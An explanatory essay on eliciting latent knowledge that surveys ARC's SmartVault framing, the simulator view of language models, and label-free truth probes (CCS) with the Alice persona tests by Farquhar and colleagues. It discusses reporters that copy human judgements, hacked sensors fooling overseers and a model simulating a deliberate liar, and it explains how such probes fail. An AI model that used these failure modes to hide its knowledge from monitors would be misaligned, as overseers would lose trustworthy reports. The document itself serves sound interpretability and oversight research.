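# Does a language model that simulates characters have beliefs of its own to elicit?

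## What eliciting latent knowledge assumes and what the simulator view denies

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows, even when people cannot check the answer. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) named the problem in December 2021 and assumed that such a system knows things. Other researchers dispute this assumption for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They think a language model simulates characters, and any apparent belief belongs to the character it is simulating at the time.

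Suppose a user asks a language model to play Aristotle and then asks whether the Sun orbits the Earth. The model answers, in character, that it does. When the user drops the role and asks again, the model answers that the Earth orbits the Sun. If something inside the model represented Aristotle's answer as wrong while the model was giving it, a good enough instrument might detect that. If not, an instrument might find Aristotle's opinion, or that of the helpful assistant who usually answers, and there may be no further fact about what the model itself believes.

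### Predicting text, and looking inside

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) and computes how likely each possible token is to come next. This is a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), where w₁ to wₙ are the tokens so far. To generate text, a program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the end and runs the model again. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the model gives more probability to the tokens that actually come next in a huge body of human writing. A model with only this training is called a base model. Developers usually then turn the base model into an assistant through post-training, often by rewarding answers that people or other models rate highly. The Assistant is a persona, a character that the model plays by default.

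Between input and output the text passes through a series of layers. At each layer the model computes a list of numbers for every token, and these numbers are its activations. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, explain where in them one should look for a verdict on a sentence. In the models they study, information flows only forward, so in "The earth is round" the numbers at "The" carry nothing about the rest of the sentence, while those at "round" can draw on all of it. A researcher can therefore feed the model many true and false sentences, record the activations at the last word of each, and train a small classifier to tell the true ones from the false. Such a classifier is a probe. (Contrast-consistent search, a method from 2022, trains a probe without the true/false labels.)

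A probe can score well without detecting truth. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on LLaMA 30b, a model from Meta, using sentences about topics such as animals, cities and companies. On scientific facts, a subject missing from the training set, the probes were right 81 to 83 percent of the time. On negated versions of such facts ("The earth doesn't orbit the sun"), they were right only 37 to 41 percent of the time, worse than guessing. The probes had evidently learned to detect something that correlates with truth in plain affirmative sentences but is not a reliable sign of truth in negated ones.

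### A predictor, a reporter and two ways to answer

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, work mostly with an imaginary case that involves no language model. A building called the SmartVault holds a diamond, and an AI operates its defences through sequences of actions too complicated for the owner to follow. The AI uses a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs the footage the camera would record next. The AI runs many sequences through the predictor and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people.

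Footage of a safe diamond can mean that the diamond is safe or that a thief has hacked the camera. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" argues that if the predictor correctly foresees what a hacked camera will show, it must in some sense "know" about the hacking (the paper's quotation marks). The paper therefore adds a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train the reporter only on scenes they understand. The hope is that it will also answer honestly about scenes they don't understand.

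The trouble is that two quite different reporters would pass this training. A direct translator answers from what the predictor itself takes to be true. A human simulator answers as a human observer would after watching the footage. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a 2022 post about a contest for solutions, sets out the difference for two worlds with identical footage:

| What happens | What the camera shows | Human simulator: "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" | Direct translator: same question |
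|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | A safe diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief hacks the camera and takes the diamond | A safe diamond | Yes | No |

In scenes that people understand, the honest reporter and the human simulator give the same answers and get the same score, so the training data don't favor the honest one. If the labelers make a mistake, the human simulator scores better because it copies the mistake.

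To define honest translation precisely, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets, networks of variables in which arrows show what depends on what. The predictor might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The human has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "out of the country". A direct translator would search the points for the diamond, set the human's variable to match and answer from that. A human simulator would use only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would conclude. The Alignment Research Center announced the work in *ARC's first technical report*, a post that describes learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty.

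Eliciting latent knowledge assumes less about the predictor than belief in any rich sense. Christiano and colleagues confine themselves to concrete questions about the outside world and leave aside what the AI is trying to do. They are most confident that a model knows its answer is wrong when it correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event while denying that the event occurred. But they do need the predictor to contain something that can be translated into human terms. In a footnote, they concede that they cannot say precisely what the functions from the predictor's variables to the human's should do, or even why anyone should expect such functions to exist.

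"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also mentions a risk of inspecting the network instead of training a reporter. A researcher looking for a neuron that represents "there is a diamond" might find one that represents "a human thinks there is a diamond". In the SmartVault example, the only rival point of view is the human observer's, whereas a language model has learned to write from many, including Aristotle's.

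### The simulator and its characters

The word "simulator" has a second use in this debate, unrelated to the human simulator, a kind of reporter. In September 2022 janus, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, proposed the word for any model trained to predict data, and called the things such a model generates when run "simulacra". A simulacrum may be a character with apparent beliefs and goals, or something with neither, such as the weather in a story.

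janus compared the trained network to a law of nature. In Conway's Game of Life, a fixed rule decides which cells of a grid live or die at each step, and under that rule a small pattern called a glider travels across the grid. The rule itself does not travel anywhere. Likewise, the laws of physics govern every movement of a student who fails an exam, but nobody concludes that physics has not mastered the syllabus. On this view it is a similar mistake to watch a language model fail a test and conclude that the network lacks the ability, because a different prompt might have set a more capable character to work. The comparison does not require the network to re-run Aristotle's brain. The text is what evolves from step to step, and the network supplies the rule for the next step.

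Older writing about AI risk mostly assumed that the system being trained is also the agent that acts. That tends to be true in reinforcement learning, where training rewards a system for what it achieves. For example, a program that learned chess by winning is also the player. Training a base model only compares each token it predicts with the real one, so the model gets no reward for what its characters achieve, whether a villain's scheme succeeds or fails. Two characters with opposite aims can appear in the same scene, and both can disappear when the scene changes.

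janus's general statement of this is the prediction orthogonality thesis, which holds that a model with prediction as its objective can simulate agents with any goals at all, and with any degree of skill up to the limit of the model's own power. The name adapts an older thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. One consequence is that a better predictor need not generate cleverer characters, since it also gets better at predicting fools. janus attached a condition, namely that training has really produced a model that aims at prediction and nothing else. And the thesis concerns goals. Still, much the same seems to hold for opinions, because a better predictor should produce a more faithful Aristotle, errors included.

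Even so, janus credited GPT, OpenAI's family of language models, with a vast store of knowledge that the right prompt can draw out, and distinguished what it shows under any one prompt from what it "actually" knows, again in quotation marks. janus did deny that GPT is an oracle, a system built to give true answers, because its training rewards realistic text, which is often false. janus also warned against applying the exam comparison in full, since the rule and the things it governs play different roles in a language model than they do in nature. janus left several questions to the reader, including whether GPT has superhuman knowledge, and advised asking first whether the question concerns the simulator or its simulacra.

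### Role play all the way down

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) adopted janus's vocabulary and came to a firmer conclusion about belief. It starts with how a simple chatbot works. A hidden prompt describes a helpful assistant and gives some sample dialogue, and the base model continues the text with what such a character would plausibly say. The chatbot is playing a part, but in the paper's view it is closer to an improviser who has not settled on a part than to an actor, who usually knows the part in advance.

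"Role play with large language models" illustrates this with the game of twenty questions. The user asks the chatbot to think of an object, then asks whether it is alive (no), whether it would fit in a pocket (yes), and so on. Each answer rules out some objects. The user gives up, and the chatbot names a key. The user then regenerates the last reply. The program samples from the same distribution again, and this time the chatbot names a coin, which fits all the earlier answers equally well. Someone who had settled on a key at the start could not honestly do this. The paper describes the remaining objects as existing "in superposition", and it describes characters in the same way. At any moment there is a distribution over the characters that fit the conversation so far, and it narrows as the conversation goes on. The paper adds that the chatbot could easily commit to an object by writing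 it down in a hidden monologue.

The game is good evidence that nothing had fixed the secret object, but it is weaker evidence about facts, because a user who regenerates the answer to "What is the capital of France?" will normally get Paris every time. Shanahan and colleagues themselves say that a chatbot that is making things up gives widely varying replies when the user regenerates them, while one that is wrong "in good faith" keeps giving much the same reply.

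Their example of a false statement made in good faith is about the football World Cup. Developers freeze a model's weights before Argentina wins in 2022, and the model has no way to look up the news or the date. In its role as a helpful assistant, it tells the user that the world champions are France, who won in 2018. From a person, this would be an honest mistake. They prefer to say that the chatbot is playing a character who tries to tell the truth and believes what a knowledgeable person would have believed in 2018, rather than that the chatbot itself has a false belief. They write that the underlying simulator has no beliefs, preferences or goals of its own, "not even simulated versions".

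The paper leaves more room for what ELK needs than that phrase suggests. It attributes the World Cup kind of error to incorrect information encoded in the model's weights. Information that can be incorrect is information about something, and a probe might look for it. The paper also leaves open whether simulacra are explicitly represented inside the model, and a probe could provide direct evidence on that. Finally, it limits its argument to base models. It calls the effect of fine-tuning (further training, including what turns a base model into an assistant) unclear, and allows that the distinction between simulator and simulacra may start to break down. This exception is large because the assistants that most people use have all been fine-tuned. Shanahan has since written, on a page about *Large Language Models*, that the present limitation is not inherent, and that overcoming it would gradually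 make it legitimate to ascribe beliefs more literally.

### Why prediction might need truth

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that the training objective alone can't settle whether a language model has beliefs of its own. They were responding to a 2022 paper by Shanahan and to the 2021 paper in which Emily Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots". Shanahan and Bender's group had both argued that a language model's internal workings cannot be sensitive to truth because the model only predicts which words follow which.

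Levinstein and Herrmann think this confuses an end with the means to it. An investor may care only about returns, but she still has beliefs about companies, because she uses them to get those returns. Similarly, tracking what is true could be a good way for a language model to predict the next token. They do not claim that language models must therefore have beliefs. They point to models from evolutionary theory in which accurate beliefs bring no advantage, and to others in which an organism does better by forming no beliefs. They conclude that whether language models have beliefs is "largely an empirical matter".

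This seems right, and it defeats the short argument from next-token prediction, but it helps less with the Aristotle example. Tracking astronomy helps a model predict a table of planetary orbits, and tracking what Aristotle thought helps it predict a dialogue with him. Training on prediction favours tracking both, so there is no assurance that a probe will find only one of them.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

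Much of the disagreement comes from treating these claims about a language model as one:

1. It encodes information about the world.
2. It has one representation of truth that holds across characters.
3. It has beliefs.

All the writers discussed here accept that the model encodes information. janus accepts that GPT has a store of knowledge, and Shanahan and colleagues describe information in the weights. This is a weak claim, since an encyclopedia encodes information too. In the Aristotle case, it means only that the weights contain what the model needs to answer correctly once the user stops asking it to play the role.

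The claim that a model has a single representation of truth is much stronger than the claim that it encodes information, and does not follow from it. The activations may mark "the Sun orbits the Earth" as false whoever is speaking, while the model works out separately what Aristotle would say. Or they may mark only what the current speaker accepts, so that the sentence is marked true while the model plays Aristotle and false when it returns to playing the Assistant. The conversation would read the same either way. Levinstein and Herrmann include "believed by person X" among the properties that a probe could mistake for truth. The difference matters a great deal for ELK, because if the activations track only the current speaker, a reporter that translated them perfectly would still report Aristotle's astronomy. Researchers can test this by recording activations while the model plays a role.

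Even a representation of truth that stayed the same through every role would leave open whether a model has beliefs, although it would go some way towards what Shanahan's 2022 paper required for belief in the fullest sense, a capacity to distinguish truth from falsehood. Levinstein and Herrmann borrow three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for when a pattern of activations represents a property: it must carry information about the property, the system must use it in doing its task, and it must be capable of misrepresenting the property. They explain the second condition with an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. His nephew can forecast prices very well by reversing every tip, but those forecasts are not the uncle's beliefs, because the uncle buys shares based on his own tips. A probe might likewise extract accurate verdicts from a model that doesn't rely on them for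 anything.

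## How Burns searched for truth inside a model in 2022, and which personas he expected to find

Training a probe on labelled sentences requires someone to know which sentences are true, but eliciting latent knowledge is about cases where nobody does. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) use contrast-consistent search (CCS), which needs no labels. They reason that if a statement is true, its negation is false, and that few other properties in a model are likely to share this logical structure. They search the activations for a pattern that has it.

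### Searching without labels

CCS takes a set of yes-no questions and pairs each one with both answers. "Are cats mammals?" becomes a contrast pair, "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The researcher runs both texts through the language model and records the activations at the last token of each. This gives two lists of numbers, φ(x⁺) for the "Yes" text and φ(x⁻) for the "No" text.

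The two texts end in different words, and one is true and the other false. CCS is designed to find the difference in truth, so it starts with a normalisation step meant to remove the effect of the last word. It subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from the activation of each "Yes" text, then does the same for the "No" texts. The two groups then no longer form separate clusters.

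A linear probe then turns each normalised list φ̃(x) into a probability that the text is true:

p(x) = σ(θ·φ̃(x) + b)

Here θ is a direction in the space of activations, b is a constant, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts θ and b and leaves the language model itself alone. It has no correct answers to aim at, so it looks for the θ and b that make this loss as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs:

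L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by assigning 0.5 to every answer, so the second term, the confidence loss, penalises a pair unless one of the two answers gets a probability near zero. CCS makes its prediction by averaging its two estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes", p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻).

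Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to the "Yes" text and 0.2 to the "No" text. The consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01, the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, and the total is 0.05. The averaged prediction is (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, so CCS answers "Yes". The table compares this with other outputs.

| p("Yes" text) | p("No" text) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total | Averaged prediction of "Yes" |
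|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Swapping 0.9 and 0.2 reverses the answer but leaves the loss unchanged, so training sorts the answers into two groups without determining which group is true. In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues tried both labelings on the test set and kept the more accurate one, so the test labels supplied one bit of information. An appendix describes how to choose without labels. If two statements fall in opposite groups, one of them is false, so "both are true" must be false and "at least one is true" must be true. The group containing the "both" statement is therefore the false one, provided the model can handle such combinations. This check would separate what someone considers true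 from what they consider false, but it wouldn't identify that person, since Aristotle's opinions would also pass.

### Results, and a prompt full of wrong answers

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, with tasks such as judging whether a review is positive, choosing the more plausible end to a story and answering questions about a passage. They mainly compared CCS with zero-shot prompting, which means asking the model directly and taking the answer to which it gives the higher probability. They adjusted these direct answers so that each of the two possible answers was chosen half the time. CCS was right 71.2 percent of the time on average, and the direct answers 67.2 percent. These averages leave out T0, which had trained on nine of the ten datasets. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7 percent, so CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between the direct answers and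 the probe. The accuracy of CCS also varied about half as much as that of the direct answers when the wording of the prompt changed.

Results varied widely between models. CCS reached 82.1 percent on UnifiedQA, a model with extra training in answering questions, but only 61.7 percent on GPT-J. Of the six models, GPT-J is the closest to a simulator in janus's sense, because it was trained only to predict the next token.

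There is some evidence that the probe picked up more than a quirk of each dataset. When Burns and colleagues trained a probe only on Amazon reviews and applied it to the other tasks, its accuracy averaged 71.8 percent. It is less clear that the consistency requirement made the method work, since taking the direction along which the contrast pairs differ most gave 70.1 percent. The researcher Scott Emmons later argued that the contrast pairs account for most of the method's success. If he is right, the success of CCS is weaker evidence that what it finds has the logical structure of truth.

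Chance is also a poor baseline for judging these probes. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger (2023) reported that untrained probes with random directions averaged 75 percent accuracy on some easy datasets. No probe can score below 50 percent, because only the more accurate of its two readings is kept. Burns replied that going from 75 to 95 percent still removes four fifths of the errors, and doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets.

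The closest the paper came to testing a persona was a prompt meant to mislead the model. Burns and colleagues put a series of absurd answers before each question, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. They hoped the model would imitate these and answer wrongly while its activations still indicated the right answer. The prompt had little effect on the accuracy of direct answers in five of the six models. In UnifiedQA, that accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while CCS's accuracy went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent.

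This is weaker evidence than it looks. A footnote in the paper reports that a prefix of correct answers had a similar effect, so the absurd prefix may have confused UnifiedQA without making it imitate a liar. When the task was to judge film reviews, the model's most probable next words after the absurd prefix included many numbers. The model was failing to do the task, which is different from playing a character with false opinions. CCS also kept its accuracy only when applied to UnifiedQA's encoder, the part that processes the question. On the decoder, which generates the answer, its accuracy dropped from 81.0 to 73.5 percent.

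### Truth as one persona's opinion

In a companion post, *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge…" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme* (Burns, 2022), Burns wrote that the paper does not show that language models have beliefs in a very meaningful sense, or that anyone can separate what a model believes from what a human would say. He guessed that the models of the time might represent only something like "what a human would say is true". If so, even a perfect run of CCS would give the same answers as ELK's human simulator.

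Burns hoped his method would work on a future model, which he called GPT-n, that knows things people don't. People cannot write reliable labels for such a model. Because his method uses no labels, it treats questions the same way whether or not people can check the answers, so he took its success on the checkable ones as some evidence that it would work on the rest.

Burns had three worries about applying CCS to GPT-n. First, the method might be too unreliable, though he expected further work to fix that. Second, GPT-n might contain a great deal of knowledge without ever computing whether a given sentence is true. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, has superhuman concepts that aren't connected to language, and GPT-n's knowledge might be similar. Third, because GPT-n would still learn from human text, it would presumably also represent what a human would say, and CCS might find that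 instead.

His answer to the worry about MuZero relies on personas. Imagine a prompt that lists questions too hard for any human, each with its correct answer. A good enough predictor should carry on with correct answers, assuming that it knows them in any reasonable sense of the word. To do this it has to infer that the writer is truthful, and it has to work out what is true. The prompt need not make such a writer certain. Burns suggests that the model may treat a text as the product of a mixture of possible personas and simulate each one that is probable enough. In symbols:

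P(next token | text) = Σₖ P(persona k | text) × P(next token | text, persona k)

If a truthful superhuman speaker makes up even 5 percent of this sum, the model predicts better by getting that speaker's words right. Representing whether the claims in the text are true helps it do so. The model would not have to output the truth for a probe to find it, as long as the truth is represented in the activations.

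One reader doubted that the truth would be more useful for predicting text than the worldview of the most accurate human authors. Burns agreed that in many settings it probably would not be, but he hoped it would be in settings like the list of correct answers.

The mixture argument yields the opinion of one more character, who happens to be right. Burns would probably not mind, since he says in a footnote that he has no strong philosophical commitments about what honesty means in a model, and that he cares whether it would be fine to act as though the answers were true. By that standard, it makes no difference whether accurate opinions belong to the model or to an expert it is simulating. But it matters whether those opinions are present when the prompt calls for someone else. In a dialogue with Aristotle, for example, the superhuman expert's share of the mixture may be close to zero.

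### Narrowing the candidates

Burns thought it likely that CCS would by default run into the problem of finding some other truth-like feature. His plan for solving it rests on four hypotheses:

1. GPT-n will consistently represent only a small number of truth-like features.
2. Researchers can find all of them, for instance by running CCS repeatedly and requiring each new feature to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones.
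3. One of them will be whether the input is actually true, so that only a few bits of information are needed to pick it out. Burns usually imagined one to three bits, which means choosing among two to eight candidates.
4. Researchers can supply those bits without labels.

For the first hypothesis, he argued that when a model answers a random question, it is useful for it to compute whether a statement is true and whether a human would think it is. He saw little use in computing whether Bill Gates in particular would think so, unless the prompt asks for Bill Gates. This exception applies whenever a user asks the model to play a role.

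The fourth hypothesis comes with two proposed tests. The first, which Burns credits to Beth Barnes, applies if the only candidates are "what a human would say" and "what GPT-n believes". Researchers would pick questions that no human can answer. The human feature should then give about 50/50, while the model's own belief should give a confident "True" or "False". A reader objected that people are often confident when they have been deceived, as the SmartVault's owner would be after watching hacked footage. Burns replied that researchers can choose questions on which people have no real opinion.

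That reply deals with the deceived owner but not with a persona who has opinions about everything. The CCS loss also pushes every answer away from 0.5, whether or not the model contains any knowledge of the answer. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, give some reason to distrust confidence as a signal. They mixed solutions to school maths problems with political value judgements, which have no correct answer, and applied CCS and a range of other methods to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The methods were often at least as confident about the politics as about the maths. One of them, which repeatedly feeds the model's own labels back to it as examples, settled on a coherent political viewpoint and classified all the politically liberal answers as correct.

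The same risk applies to a later method that Burns helped to develop, which doesn't use the model's activations. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues search for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. Training on these labels worked as well as training on the datasets' own labels on three benchmarks, one of them about common misconceptions. But Wen and colleagues say that their method can't elicit a concept that isn't already salient to the model, and a familiar persona's opinions may be both salient and easy to predict from one another.

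Burns's second test applies to a model that represents what a misaligned AI system would say as well as what the model itself believes. Suppose researchers have found both sets of answers but don't know which is which. The two disagree exactly where the misaligned system would lie. Burns conjectured that a model simulating a deliberate liar has to keep track of when the liar is lying. If so, the disagreements should be easier to predict from the representations behind the liar's answers than from those behind the honest ones, and researchers can tell the two apart by measuring which is easier. The test depends on the character knowing the truth and hiding it. Aristotle was sincerely wrong about the Sun, so a model simulating him would have no lie to keep track of.

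### How many points of view, and how simple

Robert Huben, who reviewed the paper on a personal blog, thought the first hypothesis too optimistic. Huben reasoned that GPT is very good at role play, so it should capture much of the variety of human opinion. It could then have hundreds of truth-like features, such as a superhuman anarcho-syndicalist's and a superhuman liberal's, rather than three (a human's, an honest superhuman system's and a misaligned one's). These features would conflict in complicated, overlapping ways, and the majority might be wrong. Huben allowed that the model's own knowledge might give a stronger signal than the others, but wanted to see an experiment.

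Huben also asked whether normalisation removes the effect of the last word. Suppose a feature is +1 for texts ending in "Yes" and −1 for texts ending in "No", but has the wrong sign a tenth of the time. Its average over the "Yes" texts is 0.8. Subtracting that average leaves 0.2 for most "Yes" texts and −1.8 for the rest, with the signs reversed for "No" texts, so the sign still shows the last word nine times out of ten. A probe could get a low loss from this feature without detecting truth at all. Burns answered by email that "it also empirically just seems like the method works" and does not find odd features of this kind. Huben accepted this answer, but it did not address the objection about personas.

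To estimate the number of candidates, Roger ran CCS twenty times on the same data, forcing each new probe to be orthogonal to all the earlier ones so that it could not reuse their information. Average accuracy fell only slightly. On UnifiedQA, removing the first direction lowered it from 92 to 91 percent. Since combinations of these probes often work too, Roger concluded that picking out the model's beliefs would take at least 20 bits, or a choice among about a million candidates, where Burns had imagined one to three. On new questions, the loss was sometimes above 0.20, the score for answering 0.4 every time, so some of these probes were not very truth-like even by the method's own standard.

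Burns replied under Roger's post that he had never claimed to find a unique direction. If twenty probes sort statements into true and false in roughly the same way, he would count them as one. This is a fair reply to the count, but it doesn't help with Huben's objection either. The datasets contain questions such as whether a film review is positive, on which a human, an anarcho-syndicalist and a superhuman AI would mostly agree. Twenty probes that agree there could belong to one point of view or to twenty. Only questions on which the points of view differ could separate them. (Later writers also argued that the number of truth-like features could be astronomically large, and proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the CCS loss.)

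Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the ELK report, was less worried about rival features. In comments on Burns's post, he argued that they matter little if the model represents truth very simply, for example along a single direction. A probe that reads off that direction is much simpler than one that computes answers designed to look true, and stricter consistency checks should rule out the remaining rivals. He was more worried that the representation might not be so simple once a model understands things that people don't, especially if what it learns is no longer tied to human text. He thought it more likely than not that reporting the truth would be the simpler option, at least for some time after models pass human level. Burns gave his own version of the hypothesis a 75 to 80 percent chance, mostly because he thought it would be easy to modify a model so that the hypothesis held.

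Christiano's argument works well against a rival that has to calculate what would fool people, but it seems weaker against a character. He also wrote that CCS matching the direct answers did not surprise him, because he would expect a model to have clean features very similar to what it is about to output. A model playing Aristotle is about to output Aristotle's opinion, which could be as simple to read off as the truth.

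## How Farquhar and colleagues tested whether the search finds a character's opinion, 2023

Burns and colleagues tried contrast-consistent search (CCS) on a prompt full of absurd answers, but not on one containing a character with opinions. A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues put such a character, called Alice, into the prompt and checked whether the probes gave the right answers or hers (*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, 2023). The group, mostly at Google DeepMind, had hoped to use CCS in a deception detector that would compare a model's knowledge with its output. They define knowledge as whatever in a model's weights makes its predictions consistently successful, so they don't need to settle whether a model believes anything.

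### Alice's opinion can have zero loss

The CCS loss is low when a probe gives confident, opposite outputs to the two texts of a contrast pair. The paper's first theorem is that, for any yes-or-no answers to a set of questions, however wrong, some probe gives exactly those answers and has a loss of zero.

Suppose the questions ask whether film reviews are positive, and a probe's output depends only on Alice's opinion of each review. When she thinks a review is positive, the probe outputs 1 for the text ending in "positive" and 0 for the text ending in "negative". When she thinks it is negative, the probe does the reverse.

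| Actual sentiment | Alice's opinion | p("positive" text) | p("negative" text) | CCS loss | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 1 | 0 | 0 | Positive |
| Positive | Negative | 0 | 1 | 0 | Negative |
| Negative | Positive | 1 | 0 | 0 | Positive |
| Negative | Negative | 0 | 1 | 0 | Negative |

In the first row, the consistency loss is [1 − (1 − 0)]² = 0 and the confidence loss is min{1, 0}² = 0. Both losses are also zero in the other rows. The probe agrees with Alice about all four reviews and is right about two. Labelling each review by a coin toss would also give a loss of zero. There are 16 ways to sort four reviews into positive and negative, and about 10³⁰¹ ways to sort a thousand, and every one of them gives a loss of zero.

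A second theorem extends this to probes whose outputs aren't exactly 0 and 1. Wherever the probe disagrees with Alice, Farquhar and colleagues subtract both of its outputs from 1. If it gave 0.9 and 0.2, it now gives 0.1 and 0.8, which reverses its answer. To keep the loss the same, they had to correct the confidence term, which rewarded outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. Both versions of the probe then have a loss of 0.02 on this pair.

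The theorems prove that these probes exist, but not that CCS will find them. CCS uses a linear probe, which can give Alice's answers only if the model's activations contain a suitable direction. Even then, training might settle on a different one. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues acknowledge this in a companion post, though they think the burden of proof lies with anyone who expects a linear probe to find knowledge and little else. A theorem about the loss can't refute Burns and colleagues' claim that few features inside a model behave like truth, but it does show that a low loss is no evidence that a probe has found the truth.

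A reader of the post doubted that a linear probe could give Alice's answers. Her opinion appears in both texts of a contrast pair, so a probe that detected only her opinion would give both texts the same output, and its consistency loss would be high. One of the paper's authors replied that the probe detects whether the last word matches Alice's opinion. A linear probe can't compute this combination from the word and the opinion separately, so the model must already represent it as its own direction. The author reported seeing this in plots that are not in the paper. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) cites later evidence from Sam Marks that models represent such combinations even for unrelated features. A probe that judged the reviews correctly would need a similar combination, since it has to detect whether the last word matches the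 review.

### When the prompt states Alice's opinion

The main experiments used Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. Besides CCS, Farquhar and colleagues tested two simpler methods that also need no labels. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the contrast pairs differ most, and k-means sorts the pairs into two clusters. Neither imposes a consistency requirement. They ran each method with 50 random seeds, which for CCS means 50 starting points for the probe, and reported every run. Burns and colleagues had kept only the run with the lowest loss.

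As a first check, Farquhar and colleagues ended half of the film reviews with the word "Banana" and half with "Shed". The CCS probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, while many of the probes sorted the reviews perfectly by their final word.

They then replaced the random words with an opinion. The prompt introduces Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. After the review comes "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random. The prompt then asks "What do you think?", and the contrast pair is the two possible answers, "I think it is positive" and "I think it is negative". All three methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but did poorly at predicting whether the review was positive.

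The model's activations still contained information about the reviews. In a plot of the activations, the contrast pairs fall into two large groups according to Alice's opinion, and each group divides again according to the review. A probe trained with labels could still classify the reviews. Alice's opinion was more prominent in the activations, so the methods without labels found it first.

T5, one of the models that Burns and colleagues had used, gave similar results. The effect was weaker in a version of T5 further trained to follow instructions. Alice had to state her opinion several times before the probes clearly picked it up, and even then some CCS probes tracked the sentiment of the reviews instead.

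Farquhar and colleagues caution in a footnote that the probes may not have found a character's beliefs. The prompt contains the word "positive" or "negative" twice, once as Alice's opinion and once at the end. A probe that detected whether the two words match would give the same results without needing to represent Alice at all.

The wording raises another problem. If everyone copies Alice, then whoever says "I think it is positive" presumably copies her too, so the statement is true when Alice thinks the review is positive, even if it is negative. The probes may therefore have detected what the speaker was about to say, which is the kind of feature Christiano had expected a model to represent cleanly.

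Laurito and colleagues repeated the test on six smaller models and found a weaker effect. On Mistral-7B, CCS averaged only 56 percent accuracy on the reviews. Most of its probes no longer gave the right answers, but few gave Alice's instead. Accuracy rose to 77 percent when Laurito and colleagues first sorted the contrast pairs into clusters and normalised each cluster separately, which removes much of the difference that Alice's opinion makes. They say this method only removes distractions and can't be used to distinguish a model's knowledge from that of an agent it is simulating.

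Canavan and colleagues found a related effect in 2026 with a wider range of methods, including some that prompt the model instead of probing it. They gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to school maths problems, one right and one wrong, and added a remark that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. The remark lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding stray punctuation to the chosen solution usually lowered it by less than 5 points, and changing the solution's tense by less than 2. A character's agreement therefore disrupts the methods more than a superficial change to the text does, but this doesn't show that they were finding the character's opinion.

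### When the prompt only implies her opinion

A third test avoids the problem of matching words. Farquhar and colleagues asked for the topic of a short text, offering two choices such as "company" and "animal". The prompt begins with three examples that Alice has answered. In the modified version, she is an anti-capitalist who gives the wrong answer whenever the topic is a company, and the prompt explains why. A new text follows, and the prompt ends with Alice saying "Choice 1" or "Choice 2". The prompt doesn't state her opinion of the new text, so a probe can track that opinion only by combining the topic with what the prompt says about her.

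Half of the new texts were about companies. CCS separates answers into two groups but doesn't determine which group is true, so Farquhar and colleagues chose the true group using only texts on the other topics. A probe that matched Alice's opinion would be right about films and animals and wrong about companies. Almost half of the 50 CCS probes showed this pattern. The rest mostly gave the correct topic, as did PCA and k-means. The probes differed only in their random starting points, so a researcher who trained only one could have got either Alice's answers or the right ones.

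This is the paper's best evidence that CCS can find a character's point of view, but it comes from one method on one model. The instruction-trained version of T5 stayed accurate on companies. With the original T5, the probes had mostly learned to tell companies from everything else.

The question is also ambiguous, because the text to judge is a statement about what Alice says. If she always avoids the word "company", then "Alice says Choice 2" is true when choice 2 is the wrong topic. A probe whose output matches her answers could therefore be classifying the statement correctly, and one whose output matches the right topic could be failing to account for the words "Alice says".

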